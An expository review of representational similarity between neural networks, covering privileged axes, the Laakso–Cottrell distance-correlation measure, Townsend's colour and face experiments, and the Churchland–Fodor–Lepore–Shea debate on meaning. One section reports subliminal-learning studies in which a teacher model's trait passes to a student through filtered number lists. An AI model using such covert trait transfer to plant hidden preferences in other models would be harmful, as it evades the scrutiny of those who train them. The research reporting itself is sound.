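If a network applies a function such as ReLU to each unit separately, its units are not interchangeable with arbitrary directions, so single units can matter as well as relative geometry. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) uses the term "privileged basis" for a layer that encourages features to line up with the units' axes, though it notes that they often don't.

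Separately trained networks can use different axes, but they cannot use arbitrary ones. Brown and colleagues tested this on an image network with 92% accuracy. They randomly rotated the totals that enter the first layer's ReLU units, froze that layer and retrained the rest, then did the same for each subsequent layer. The rotation preserved all distances between the totals, but retraining could not restore the lost accuracy. As more layers were rotated, the error rose about as much as if those layers had never been trained.

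The language-model study by de Varda and colleagues examined the residual stream, the running sum to which each layer adds its output. No function acts on its units one at a time, so there is less reason to expect its axes to be special. A random rotation still lowered the average correlation between matched units from 0.27 to 0.25, with a drop in all twelve pairs of models. It also weakened the match between model units and small regions of the human brain during reading, from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another.

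These differences are consistent but small, and a rotation chosen to maximise the match did far better than the original axes in every comparison. de Varda and colleagues therefore call the axes "partially canonical". The original axes' advantage over random rotations was close to zero before training and grew during training. One possible cause is Adam, a common training method that adjusts the step size for each weight separately and so treats the original axes differently from other axes.

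The effect is stronger in perception. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) asked in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* whether the tuning of individual neurons is arbitrary. De Varda and colleagues report that in vision and hearing, the original axes of networks and brains come much closer to the best possible match. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) attributes such axes to the demands of the task. A measure based only on distances cannot detect this agreement, because it gives the same result for every rotation of the axes.

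### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, offers indirect evidence of how much of a network's internal arrangement is specific to that network. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a version in which researchers instruct a language model, the teacher, to love cats and then have it continue lists of random numbers. They filter out everything except the numbers and train a second model, the student, on the lists. The student then names cats as its favourite animal more often. Cloud and colleagues found this transfer only when teacher and student came from the same or closely matched starting models.

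A simpler experiment shows why a shared start could matter. The teacher learns to classify handwritten digits, and has some extra outputs that its training never corrects. A student with the same starting weights learns only to reproduce those extra outputs for images of random noise, yet it becomes much better than chance at classifying digits. Let d be the total change in the teacher's weights and J a table of how much each extra output changes when each weight moves slightly. For small changes, the teacher's extra outputs differ from the student's by Jd, and a training step moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJd. The dot product of this step with d is

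d · JᵀJd = |Jd|² ≥ 0

so the step never leads away from the teacher's weights and usually leads towards them. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, derive a similar guarantee for the digit outputs themselves in an idealised case with one teacher step. If the student starts elsewhere, its J is different, and its extra outputs differ from the teacher's for reasons unrelated to digits. In their experiments, a shared start was strictly necessary.

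For language models, it no longer looks strictly necessary. Tang and colleagues varied what teacher and student had in common and compared each student with controls trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The table gives the share of students whose preference for the target animal was stronger than every control's, and the median gain among those students in percentage points.

| Teacher and student have in common | Pythia | OLMo |
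|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 97%, 35.3 points | 86%, 9.6 points |
| Only the starting weights | 47%, 6.0 points | 37%, 2.1 points |
| Only the data order (Pythia) or text collection (OLMo) | 16%, 1.9 points | 48%, 3.4 points |
| Neither | 19%, 0.8 points | 37%, 2.5 points |

Some transfer occurred in every condition, even between Pythia and OLMo, but it was far stronger when the teacher and student came from the same model. Shared starting weights clearly helped in Pythia but not in OLMo. When students learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities instead of number lists, pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage.

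The effect is also fragile. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer in either direction between larger OLMo and Qwen models. Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they trained all of a student's weights rather than a small add-on. Tang and colleagues, however, did find it in Pythia when training all the weights.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the student needs the same internal links as the teacher between a preference and a shift in number choices. If training on similar text doesn't create those links, the two models can share them only by starting from the same weights. The weak transfer between separately trained models suggests that similar training creates some of the links. But number lists have a much larger effect within one model, which suggests that most of the links are specific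 to each model.

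## Laakso and Cottrell's test on colour-naming networks

Laakso and Cottrell gave two networks the same inputs, measured the distances between activation patterns within each network, and compared the two sets of distances. This avoids matching units or features one by one, which recovers little of what two networks may share. The method also works for networks of different sizes, because the distance between two patterns is a single number however many units a layer has.

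### How the measure works

The Laakso–Cottrell measure takes three steps:

1. Run the same m inputs through both trained networks and record the hidden activation pattern for each input.
2. In each network, calculate the Euclidean distance between every two patterns. There are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, which is 3 for three inputs and 196,251 for 627.
3. List the pairs in the same order for both networks, and calculate the Pearson correlation between the two lists of distances.

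If d and e are the distances for the same pair in the two networks, and d̄ and ē are the averages of the two lists, the correlation is

r = Σ(d − d̄)(e − ē) / √[Σ(d − d̄)² × Σ(e − ē)²]

where Σ means adding up over all pairs. A score of 1 means that a graph of one network's distances against the other's is a rising straight line. A score of −1 means a falling line, and 0 means no linear relation.

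Three made-up networks, X, Y and Z, respond to a red, an orange and a blue sample. Their activities can fall outside the range from 0 to 1.

| | Network X | Network Y | Network Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern for red | (0, 0) | (2, 0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Pattern for orange | (0, 1) | (2, 0, 2) | (4, 3) |
| Pattern for blue | (4, 3) | (2, 8, 6) | (0, 1) |
| Red to orange | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Red to blue | 5 | 10 | 1 |
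| Orange to blue | 4.47 | 8.94 | 4.47 |

Y is a copy of X at double the size, with an extra unit whose activity is always 2. Every distance in Y is therefore twice the distance in X, so X and Y correlate at 1. The distances in X and in Z both average 3.49. The deviations from this average are −2.49, 1.51 and 0.98 in X, and 1.51, −2.49 and 0.98 in Z. The products of these deviations add up to −6.56, and the squared deviations add up to 9.44 in each network, so r = −6.56/9.44, or about −0.69.

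Z has the same three points as X, with orange and blue swapped. The two triangles are identical, and the score is negative only because the comparison matches patterns by the input that produced them.

Shifting, rotating, mirroring or uniformly rescaling a network's patterns does not change the score. Neither does adding the same amount to every distance, which is a drawback. A network with distances of 11, 15 and 14.47 would correlate at 1 with X, although its three colours are almost equally far apart and X has red and orange close together. A perfect score therefore guarantees the same pattern of longer and shorter distances, but the relative geometry can still differ.

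*Learned Categorical Perception in Neural Nets* (1995) calculates the distances between hidden patterns for all pairs of eight lines, in networks trained to reproduce their input. Laakso and Cottrell later used such distances to score how alike two networks are.

### The experiments of 1998

The colour samples came from a database of 627 spectrophotometer readings, all of them red, yellow, green, blue or purple. Laakso and Cottrell encoded them in four ways, which they likened to the sensory systems of different species.

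| Encoding | Input units | What the units receive |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 12 | Light intensity at twelve wavelengths, from 0 to 1 |
| Binary | 96 | Each intensity as a binary number of eight digits |
| Gaussian | 60 | Each intensity as a bump of activity across five units |
| Sequential | 3 | The three digits of the sample's place in the list, from 001 to 627 |

The sequential encoding contains no information about light. A network can learn from it only because the list was sorted by colour, starting with 115 reds and then 120 yellows. Even so, the distance between two samples' encodings doesn't reliably match their distance in the list. Samples 245 and 345 are encoded as close together as samples 244 and 245, because in both cases a single digit differs by one.

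For each encoding, Laakso and Cottrell trained five networks with three hidden units and different starting weights. They trained on 523 samples and held back 104 to decide when to stop. Then they ran all the samples through each network, measured the distances between the resulting hidden-layer activation patterns, and correlated those distances between networks.

Correlations between networks with the same encoding were always above 0.87. Correlations among the networks with real, binary and Gaussian encodings were all above 0.8, and correlations between these networks and the sequential ones were somewhat lower.

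This result is less surprising where the encodings were already similar. Laakso and Cottrell also applied their measure to the inputs and found higher correlations than they had expected. The real and Gaussian inputs correlated at nearly 1, so networks trained on them received inputs with almost the same geometry. The binary inputs correlated with both at about 0.6, so the hidden layers were more alike than the inputs. Only the sequential encoding was radically different, with inputs almost uncorrelated with the rest.

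In a second experiment, Laakso and Cottrell varied the number of hidden units from one to ten and used only the sequential encoding and a real encoding with all 61 original wavelengths. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task. Among those with three to ten, the average correlation between networks of different sizes was 0.934 for each encoding. Ten more networks with five hidden units and different starting weights gave averages of 0.929 for the real encoding and 0.944 for the sequential one. Correlations between the hidden layers and the inputs averaged only 0.23 for the real encoding and 0.33 for the sequential one, so the hidden layers were not copies of the inputs.

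However, the correlation between the two encodings fell to about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell attributed this to shorter training, because they now stopped once the error on the held-back samples had not improved for 50 passes through the data. That is plausible, but they did not test it by training the same networks for longer. The order of the list may also have contributed. The list puts red and purple at opposite ends, although many purples reflect some long-wavelength light, as reds do, so the two encodings may favour different arrangements of the five colours.

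Laakso and Cottrell published a longer version in 2000, and accounts of it conflict. According to Shea, it compares only the rank order of the distances, using point alienation. Shea also reports that the encodings have 96, 12, 5 and 1 input units. Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, says it uses Pearson's correlation, with 3 to 96 input units. Townsend also repeated all the experiments and got similar results. The choice of statistic affects individual scores more than the general finding. In the example above, the order of the three distances in Z is the reverse of the order in X, so a rank-based score would be −1 instead of −0.69.

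### How much the shared colour names explain

All these networks learned to give the same names to the same samples. This alone raises the score, because training on categories brings together the patterns for samples with the same name and moves apart those for samples with different names. Harnad, Hanson and Lubin (1991), in *Categorical Perception and the Evolution of Supervised Learning in Neural Nets*, found this effect in networks that first learned to discriminate a set of stimuli and then to categorise them.

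Neural collapse is the limiting case. In two fully collapsed networks with the same labels, the distance between two samples is zero if they share a name and some fixed amount if they don't. Both lists of distances have zeros in the same places, so they correlate at 1, even if one network receives light intensities and the other receives places in a list. The score would show only that the networks sort the samples in the same way, which is already clear from their outputs. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues make the related argument that representational similarity analysis, a similar method used in neuroscience, can lead to incorrect inferences about mechanism.

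A layer with three hidden units cannot collapse fully on five colours, but it can come close enough to produce a strong correlation between two networks' distances. Suppose each colour forms a tight cluster at one corner of the cube-shaped activation space, and two networks assign the five colours to corners at random. The distance between two corners is 1, √2 or √3, and which colours are close in one network is unrelated to which are close in the other. But about a fifth of all pairs of samples share a name, and these have a distance of zero in both networks. The average correlation between the networks' distances is therefore about 0.83. With ten hidden units, it is about 0.88, because the distances between random corners vary less.

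By this standard, the first experiment is much weaker evidence than it seems. Its correlations, above 0.8 between encodings and above 0.87 within a single encoding, are close to what tight clusters in random positions would produce.

Shea argued that high scores are not automatic, partly because networks with one or two hidden units did not reach them. But those networks had not learned the task, so they can't show whether two successful networks might differ.

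The correlation of 0.3 between the real and sequential networks is better evidence, because these networks did learn the task, with the same five names. If their clusters had been tight and at the corners of a cube, the correlation could hardly have fallen below 0.6, even if one network had placed far apart the colours that the other placed close together. The clusters must therefore have been fairly loose in at least one of the two encodings. Yet networks within each encoding still correlated at 0.934, so in at least one encoding the shared names probably explain only a small part of that correlation. The rest would have to come from something else the networks shared, and the obvious candidate is the input.

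Clusters aren't necessary for a high score either. Shea points out that two networks could arrange their patterns in the same way without forming any clusters.

### Faces: high scores without a shared arrangement

Townsend separated the effect of the names by applying the measure at three levels. The first uses all the inputs, as Laakso and Cottrell did. The second uses only the prototypes, to compare the categories' relative positions. The third uses only pairs of inputs within the same category and averages the correlations over the categories. In two fully collapsed networks, only the first would give a score of 1, because the distances at the other two levels would not vary and so could not be correlated.

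Townsend first tried this on networks that learned to recognise people in photographs from two collections. CAFE had eight pictures of each of ten people, and the Yale collection had 11 pictures of each of 15 people. For each collection, Townsend trained 105 networks with 5 to 25 hidden units and another 20 with 80. The table gives the average correlation over all pairs of networks in each group.

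| Hidden units and collection | All pictures | Prototypes | Within one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 25, CAFE | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| 5 to 25, Yale | 0.74 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| 80, CAFE | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| 80, Yale | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.87 |

The smaller networks scored 0.83 and 0.74 on the original measure, but which people they represented as alike differed almost entirely from network to network. Nearly everything the original measure detected was the sorting of pictures by person. These networks still classified about 99% of all pictures correctly, so a network can do the task well without a shared arrangement of the categories.

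Another measure, which Churchland had suggested, gives a very different result for the same prototypes. It takes the distance a between two prototypes in one network and the corresponding distance b in the other, and calculates

similarity = 1 − average of |a − b| / (a + b)

The smaller networks score 0.94 and 0.93. A score of 0.94 means corresponding distances differ by about 12% of their mean. Townsend concludes that this measure is less sensitive to differences in arrangement. The two results are compatible if all the prototypes in a network are roughly equally far apart. Corresponding distances are then similar because all the distances are, while the correlation depends on small deviations that differ from network to network. Such an arrangement would be close to that of prototypes in neural collapse, although Townsend did not test for it.

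The larger networks share an arrangement of people and much of the arrangement of each person's pictures. Townsend suggests that the smaller ones may lack the capacity to learn relations that the task doesn't require. Another possible reason is that a wide layer with random weights roughly preserves the distances between its inputs, so wide networks are already similar when training starts. Comparing the networks before training would help to separate these explanations.

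It is not clear what the shared arrangement of people is based on. Townsend looked at which faces one of the larger networks placed closest together and doubted that people would generally agree with its ordering.

### Colours: agreement beyond the names

Townsend's colour experiments are much more favourable to Laakso and Cottrell. They cover 660 networks and three tasks, one for each scale of the Munsell system, a standard way of ordering colours by human judgement. Some networks named the hue, others one of eight levels of lightness, and others one of seven levels of saturation. Each task used two collections of samples: the original 627 in five hues, measured at 61 wavelengths, and a set of 1,269 in ten hues, measured at 421 wavelengths. The networks had up to 25 hidden units, with a minimum of 2 or 5 depending on the task.

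| Task | All samples | Prototypes | Within categories | Prototypes and Munsell order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hues | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| 8 levels of lightness, 627 samples | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 7 levels of saturation, 627 samples | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| 10 hues | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| 8 levels of lightness, 1,269 samples | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.48 | 0.97 |
| 7 levels of saturation, 1,269 samples | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.97 |

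Networks trained on different tasks had much less in common, even with identical inputs. Their correlations over all samples ranged from 0.07, between hue and lightness in the larger collection, to 0.57, between hue and saturation in the smaller one. Shared inputs are therefore not enough to produce the high scores. However, this comparison does not answer the objection about shared names. A hue network and a lightness network sort the samples into different groups, so one would also expect low scores if the names alone determined them.

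The prototypes are a better test because the names alone do not determine the distances between prototypes. Every hue had its own output unit, so the correct outputs for red and purple differed just as much as those for red and green. Yet the prototypes formed a consistent arrangement that also matched the Munsell order. For hue, Townsend spaced the names evenly around a circle and correlated the distances between them with the distances between the networks' prototypes. For lightness and saturation, Townsend compared the prototype distances with the distances between levels on the Munsell scale.

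This agreement shows very little because it involves only five hues. Five prototypes have ten distances between them, and if the prototypes are evenly spaced on a circle, those distances take only two values, one for neighbours and one for all other pairs. Five names can be placed around a circle in only 12 different orders, if rotations and mirror images count as the same. A correlation of 0.89 mainly shows that the networks tend to place neighbouring hues closer together than other pairs. The networks' agreement with one another, at 0.92, rests on the same ten distances, so it shows little more.

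The ten-hue networks provide far stronger evidence. They have 45 distances between prototypes, and ten hues can be arranged around the circle in 181,440 orders, yet the match with the Munsell order is even better, at 0.97, which is hard to attribute to the names.

Much of the arrangement was already present in the light measurements. Townsend averaged the inputs for each category and compared the distances between these averages with those between the hidden prototypes. The correlation was 0.76 for five hues and 0.81 for ten. The average red input was closer to some hues than to others before training, and the networks preserved much of this pattern.

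All samples within a colour category have the same name. If the names explained all the agreement between networks, the remaining variation within each category would be unrelated from one network to another, and the within-category correlations would be near zero. They range from 0.48 to 0.81, so separately trained networks clearly agree to some extent on which reds, for example, are most alike.

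Here too, some of the agreement between networks comes from the inputs. Among samples of the same hue in the smaller collection, distances between inputs correlated at 0.54 with distances between hidden patterns. If this were the only reason two networks agreed, their hidden-pattern distances would correlate at roughly 0.54 × 0.54, or 0.29, but the observed correlation is 0.66. The same rough calculation gives a lower correlation than the one observed in all six groups, with the smallest gap for lightness in the larger collection (0.30 against 0.48).

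The remainder probably reflects the task. Every network has to weight the same differences between spectra to tell hues apart, and these differences also affect where samples fall within a cluster. For example, greyish reds and purples are harder to tell apart than vivid reds and purples, so training may leave greyish reds nearer the edge of the red cluster across networks.

The arrangement within clusters is also somewhat related to human colour judgements. Samples of one hue differ in lightness and saturation, which the hue networks never had to name. Townsend gave each sample a position in the three-dimensional Munsell space, then compared the distances between samples of the same hue with the distances between their hidden patterns. The average correlation was 0.54 for the five-hue networks and 0.49 for the ten-hue networks.

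This agreement also held when two networks had learned different sets of names from different measurements. Townsend compared the five-hue networks with the ten-hue networks on the 627 samples in both collections. The correlation was 0.90 over all samples, 0.90 for the five shared prototypes and 0.65 within hues, almost the same as among the five-hue networks alone.

The agreement within categories may depend on stopping training before the clusters become too tight. It was highest for saturation, the hardest task, where the networks classified only about 90% of samples correctly, and lowest for lightness in the larger collection, where they classified 99.95% correctly. Six groups are too few to establish a trend, but we would expect this pattern if continued training gradually replaces the useful differences within a cluster with noise, as Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto's results for image networks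 suggest.

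## Whether shared geometry amounts to shared meaning

Two colour networks with different weights and different numbers of hidden units can each produce similar activation patterns for roughly the same pairs of samples. Laakso and Cottrell hoped their measure would help to answer the separate question of whether the two networks' patterns also have the same meaning, in the way that two people can mean the same thing by "red".

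### State-space semantics and the challenge of 1992

Paul Churchland's state-space semantics holds that a concept's meaning is its position in activation space, and that concepts close together are similar in meaning. In the early form of the view, every axis stood for a property. Townsend reproduces a 1989 colour space of Churchland's in which each of three axes codes for a range of wavelengths, so a pattern's content is how strongly each range is present. Churchland suggested in *The Engine of Reason, the Seat of the Soul* (1995) that faces would need at least twenty axes.

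The view is attractive because similarity comes in degrees. No two people share all their beliefs, so if the meaning of your concepts depends on what you believe, you and I hardly ever mean exactly the same thing, but we could still mean nearly the same thing.

Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore attacked the view in *Holism: A Shopper's Guide* (1992). As Townsend summarises the objection, two people can share a thought, but their brains almost certainly never produce the same pattern of activity, because everyone's neurons are connected differently. If meaning is position along the axes, comparing two people requires pairing up their axes, and one person may have more axes than the other.

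In *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, Fodor and Lepore (1999) returned to the challenge and asked what settles the choice of axes. You can place the concept of an apple in a space of colours, because typical apples are red, or place the concept of red in a space of fruits, because typical red is the red of apples. Allowing only sensory properties as axes would settle the choice, but they found it deeply implausible that all concepts reduce to sensory properties.

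They also asked where the axes get their meaning, since a position on a redness axis cannot explain what the axis itself means. Churchland answered that the axis means redness because red things cause activity along it. But then the concept of a dog could get its meaning directly from being caused by dogs, and the space would be unnecessary.

Finally, people may have different axes. One person believes that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara. Another has never heard of Guadalajara, so has no axis for distance from it. State-space semantics gives no rule for measuring how similar their concepts of Nebraska are.

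### Churchland's reply

Churchland changed the theory in *Conceptual Similarity across Sensory and Neural Diversity* (1998). In a passage that Shea quotes, Churchland makes the content of a point depend on its position relative to the other contentful points and on its causal relations to stable features of the environment, rather than on its position along the axes. Laakso and Cottrell's measure compares these relative positions, and Churchland called their work "a decisive answer to Fodor and Lepore's challenge".

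This comparison works even when the networks have different numbers of units. Three patterns always lie in a plane, whether the layer has three units or 80, and in general m patterns never need more than m − 1 dimensions. The triangle formed by three patterns in one network can therefore have the same shape as a triangle in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that this answers the objection about brains with different numbers of neurons, and that seems right, provided both systems receive the same inputs.

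### What similarity of meaning could be used for

Fodor and Lepore replied that even a working measure of similarity would be of little use, because a theory of meaning must explain things that only sameness of meaning can explain.

One job of a theory of meaning is to specify when a sentence is true. "Nixon is dead" is true if and only if Nixon is dead. If "is dead" expressed only something similar to being dead, the sentence would be true even if Nixon were alive but in a coma on his deathbed. Calling the sentence roughly true doesn't solve the problem. It is simply false to call a dog a cat, even though cats and dogs have a lot in common.

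A theory of meaning must also explain how the meanings of words combine. People can understand an endless number of new sentences because "cat" contributes the same meaning to each sentence that contains it. Whatever is part of the meaning of "cat" is also part of the meaning of the sentence. Similarity does not carry over in this way. Cats are similar to leopards, since both are felines, and leopards are similar to explosions, since both are dangerous, but nothing in a sentence about an explosion is similar to "cat".

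Churchland could answer that this example changes the basis of comparison halfway through, whereas distances in one activation space all have the same basis. That is true, but the same problem arises within one space. If patterns less than 0.6 apart count as similar, then among the five colour samples from the start, red B is similar to purple and purple is similar to blue B. But red B is not similar to blue B, because they are 0.93 apart.

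Translation seems more promising, because translations are often only approximate. Fodor and Lepore object that a finite theory of translation can cover infinitely many sentences only by translating words and then combining the results, so it has the same problem with combination. The inexactness also builds up from one translation to the next. If network A scores 0.8 with B on the Laakso–Cottrell measure, and B scores 0.8 with C, then A and C may score as little as 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.28.

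The last job is to explain people's actions by their beliefs and desires. Someone who wants a result and believes that only one action will bring it about will normally try to take that action. This holds only if the result they want is the same as the one their belief is about. People who want diamonds don't want imitations, even though the two are very similar. A landscape with a tiger in it may closely resemble one without, but much of the point of having a mind is to respond to them differently.

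This last argument is weaker than the others because it infers similar contents from similar things. Training separates the hidden patterns of inputs that need different responses, even when the inputs are very alike. A network trained to flee from tigers would probably produce very different hidden patterns for the two landscapes.

Fodor and Lepore expected Churchland to reply that state-space semantics was never meant to do the traditional jobs of a theory of meaning, and they compared accepting it on that basis to buying "a pig in a poke". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most connectionists who favour similarity-based accounts of meaning reject or modify some of the traditional assumptions, but they have yet to produce a working alternative.

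Shea defends Churchland differently, by treating sameness of content as the limiting case of similarity, which two networks would reach if their distances correlated at exactly 1. Real systems almost never reach it, so in practice explanations have to rely on similarity. This shows that similarity is a coherent notion, but it doesn't answer the arguments about truth and combination. If no two people ever reach a correlation of 1, every actual comparison between people has to rely on similarity, which Fodor and Lepore argue cannot account for either.

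### Neurons, properties and the concept of a rock

Fodor and Lepore also thought that Churchland had answered the wrong question. They had asked how people with different beliefs can have similar concepts, whereas Laakso and Cottrell had shown how systems with different numbers of neurons can be in similar states. An axis of a neural space gives the activity of one neuron, while an axis of a semantic space gives a property, such as hardness. Fodor and Lepore likened comparing brains of different sizes to asking how a vacuum tube and a transistor can both be amplifiers, which they thought had nothing in particular to do with meaning.

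According to Shea, this objection still assumes that each unit has its own meaning. Without that assumption, an extra unit need not add anything to what the network represents. Shea considers the misunderstanding natural, because Churchland never clearly gave up the old view and in 2002 still described neurons as the dimensions of a representational space.

Shea's reply does not answer Fodor and Lepore's further demand for a reason to believe that similar neural geometry implies similar meaning. Even if every mental state is a brain state, it follows at most that identical brain states have identical contents. Nothing follows about states that are only in corresponding places in two different spaces.

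After full neural collapse, a network that classifies five colours and one that classifies five breeds of dog have the same relative geometry, so geometry alone cannot determine what their activation patterns are about. In Churchland's revised theory, causal relations to the environment must also help determine this. The Laakso–Cottrell measure relies on such relations too, because it pairs patterns by the sample that produced them. But if causal relations settle what a pattern is about, it isn't obvious what the geometry adds.

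In Fodor and Lepore's best-known example, one person thinks about things only in terms of hardness, colour from black to white, and weight. Another uses the same three dimensions plus animacy, and believes that rocks are highly animate. Both place rocks at the same point on the three dimensions they share, but it would be odd to say that they have the same concept of a rock.

Suppose I place a rock at (0.9, 0.4, 0.8), a brick at (0.9, 0.4, 0.7) and a dog at (0.3, 0.4, 0.5). You use the same coordinates but add a fourth for animacy, which is 0.9 for the rock and the dog and 0 for the brick. This example counts against Churchland's argument that two spaces with different numbers of dimensions can each contain a solid of the same shape, so the solids can be compared without difficulty. But comparing all the distances between the objects would reveal the difference between your space and mine.

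| Pair | My distance | Your distance |
|---|---|---|
| Rock to brick | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| Rock to dog | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Brick to dog | 0.63 | 1.10 |

My rock is closest to the brick and yours is closest to the dog. The correlation between our distances is −0.11, although we agree completely on three of your four dimensions.

With many concepts, however, the measure can miss such a difference. If you and I had 627 concepts and differed only about rocks, only 626 of the 196,251 distances between concepts would differ, or about 0.3%. The overall score can therefore be high even when we disagree greatly about one concept. Finding that disagreement would require separately comparing the distances from that concept to all the others.

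Fodor and Lepore also doubted that the method identifies similar brain states, because what a brain state is depends partly on its function. A pattern in a small group of neurons may cause an animal to flee, but in a larger brain the same neurons, with the same connections to one another, could have a different function or none. This objection matters less for Laakso and Cottrell's networks, which all had the same task.

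### Two people's grandmothers

People also differ in what they have experienced. *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge* (Calvo Garzón, 2003) addresses Fodor and Lepore's argument about individuals with very different histories. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, you and I know different things about our grandmothers, such as their names, ages, looks and characters. This collateral information accompanies the concept but doesn't seem to be part of its meaning. According to the encyclopedia, if everything we know shapes our activation patterns, the measured similarity between our concepts is certain to be very low.

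That conclusion is too strong. The Laakso–Cottrell measure would compare how far "grandmother" is from "aunt", "nurse", "rock" and so on in each of us. We both know that a grandmother is a person and a parent's mother, and common knowledge like this determines much of these distances. If it accounted for 80% of the variation in each person's distances, and our private knowledge was unrelated, the correlation between our distances would be about 0.8.

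It would still be unclear whether a similarity of 0.8 is enough for us to have the same concept. The obvious solution, counting only what belongs to the meaning of "grandmother" (being a parent's mother) and leaving out other facts (yours plays cards), requires a principled line between truths of meaning and truths of fact. Philosophers call this the analytic–synthetic distinction. Fodor and Lepore deny that such a line exists, and the use of similarity was supposed to make it unnecessary. The encyclopedia treats this as a problem for any theory that defines meaning by functional relations between brain states, and does not resolve it.

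Shea holds that the relations between concepts are no part of their content. If that is right, the question of whether shared geometry amounts to shared meaning does not arise. Two networks can have patterns with the same content in different arrangements, so a low Laakso–Cottrell score does not show that their contents differ.

### Shea's proposal: clusters as vehicles of content

Shea asks which physical items in a network could be the vehicles of content, the things that carry a meaning. The usual answer, that each unit stands for a feature and each pattern for a combination of features, has three problems. A unit often responds to a very mixed group of inputs, so its feature would be a long list of alternatives. Adding one unit would change the content of every pattern. And because units in a network with random weights also respond to some inputs more than others, even that network would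 have contents, which Shea considers absurd.

Shea sets four requirements for a better candidate. It should:

1. not depend on particular activation patterns or weights, since these differ between networks that do the same job;
2. correspond to something in the network that could be how it performs its task;
3. be something that other networks trained on the same task can share;
4. help to explain how the network gives correct answers for inputs outside its training set.

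Clusters seem to meet all of these conditions. Two networks can put the same samples into the same groups even if no pattern in one matches a pattern in the other. The groups result from the weights, and they matter to how the network works because nearby patterns have similar effects on the next layer. Shea finds the clusters using only the training samples that the trained network classifies correctly.

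The proposal has two versions. In the modest one, the basic vehicles are the patterns at the centres of the clusters, and every other pattern combines these and has correspondingly mixed content. In the radical version, all patterns in a cluster count as the same vehicle, much as a digital computer might treat every voltage up to 1.4 volts as a 0 and every higher voltage as a 1. Shea admits the comparison is inexact. If later layers respond to differences within a cluster, a full description also needs vehicles at a finer level.

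So far, this shows only that clusters are a useful way to describe a network. Shea's argument that they have content rests on how the network handles new inputs. If a network had merely fitted its training examples, we would have no reason to expect it to classify others correctly. But suppose it correctly classifies samples whose input values differ from any in the training set, and their activation patterns fall into existing clusters because the samples share a task-relevant property with the training samples there. Then the network's success is no accident, and explaining it requires mentioning the property that each cluster tracks.

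Failures can be explained in the same way. In a well-known but unpublished case that Shea repeats, a network learned to tell photographs with camouflaged tanks from those without, then failed badly on new photographs. All the tank pictures had been taken in the morning and the others in the afternoon, and the network had learned to detect the difference in light.

On this theory, the content of a cluster is that the current sample has a certain property. The property must be common to the samples in the cluster, distinguish them from those in other clusters, and be causally or constitutively relevant to what the outputs represent. In NETtalk, for example, the content of one large cluster would be roughly "this is a vowel". Shea excludes artificial properties such as being "red or blue or green or yellow" by requiring properties that could figure in natural laws, and leaves the question of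 which properties those are to metaphysics.

This also makes error possible. If NETtalk receives a consonant and the resulting activation pattern falls in the vowel cluster, the hidden layer misrepresents the sound as a vowel, and the output will probably be wrong too. But either error can occur without the other. The hidden layer may correctly place a sound among the vowels while the output layer picks the wrong vowel, and occasionally an error in the hidden layer may lead to the right output by luck.

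The outputs have content only because the person who trained the network decided what they stand for, and the hidden layer gets its content from the outputs. Shea suggests that in animals, evolved purposes could take the place of the trainer's intentions. Townsend writes that Shea, in a 2007 article on the same proposal, states what content a cluster should have but doesn't try to explain what gives it that content.

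### How far the proposal answers the objections

If content is a property in the world, two networks can have exactly the same content, which removes the difficulties of relying on similarity. A cluster's content is true if the sample has the property and false if it doesn't. Explaining how meanings combine remains a problem, because a cluster has no parts that stand for a subject and a predicate. Shea acknowledges that such systems are not fully compositional and that the theory does not extend to human concepts. The reply to Fodor and Lepore therefore succeeds for a much simpler kind of meaning than they had in mind.

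Collateral information may also re-enter through the training set. If every grandmother in one network's training photographs has grey hair, and the grandmothers in another's do not, the property shared by the members of the cluster may differ between the networks, even if both label the cluster "grandmother". Requiring the property to be relevant to the output narrows the options but may not leave only one.

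Shea treats a high Laakso–Cottrell score between networks with the same task and samples as sufficient, but not necessary, for shared content. Shea also took a high score to show that the networks' clusters have the same arrangement. Townsend's later tests do not support this second claim, since small face networks had high scores but largely differed in which people they represented as alike. These networks still had similar clusters, which is enough for shared content in Shea's theory.

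Networks without clusters pose a more serious difficulty. For example, a network's patterns may form a closed curve because its outputs are positions on the colour circle. It may do very well on new samples even though their patterns do not fall into separate clusters. By Shea's own reasoning, this success needs to be explained in terms of content, and the vehicles of that content would have to be positions on the curve. Shea extends the theory to tasks other than classification, but still relies on clusters or on a few main directions of variation.

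The distance between two activation patterns is sometimes a poor guide to how the next layer will respond, because some differences between patterns have no effect on an output unit. Shea suggests correcting for this by measuring distance according to how differently the patterns affect the next layer.

### Polytopes: regions defined by the output

Azhar (2016), whose account Townsend describes, makes the effect on the output the definition of a vehicle. The output weights divide activation space into regions with flat boundaries, called polytopes, and all patterns in one region lead to the same classification. The red output unit in the colour network has weights of 4, −2 and −3, so if an activity above 0.5 counts as the answer "red", its region consists of all patterns (h₁, h₂, h₃) for which

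4h₁ − 2h₂ − 3h₃ > 0

Purple, with a total of −0.2, is just outside the region, although it is far from both reds.

To find the content of a region, Azhar uses mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. For an input class x and a region y, the contribution is

p(x, y) × log₂[p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y))]

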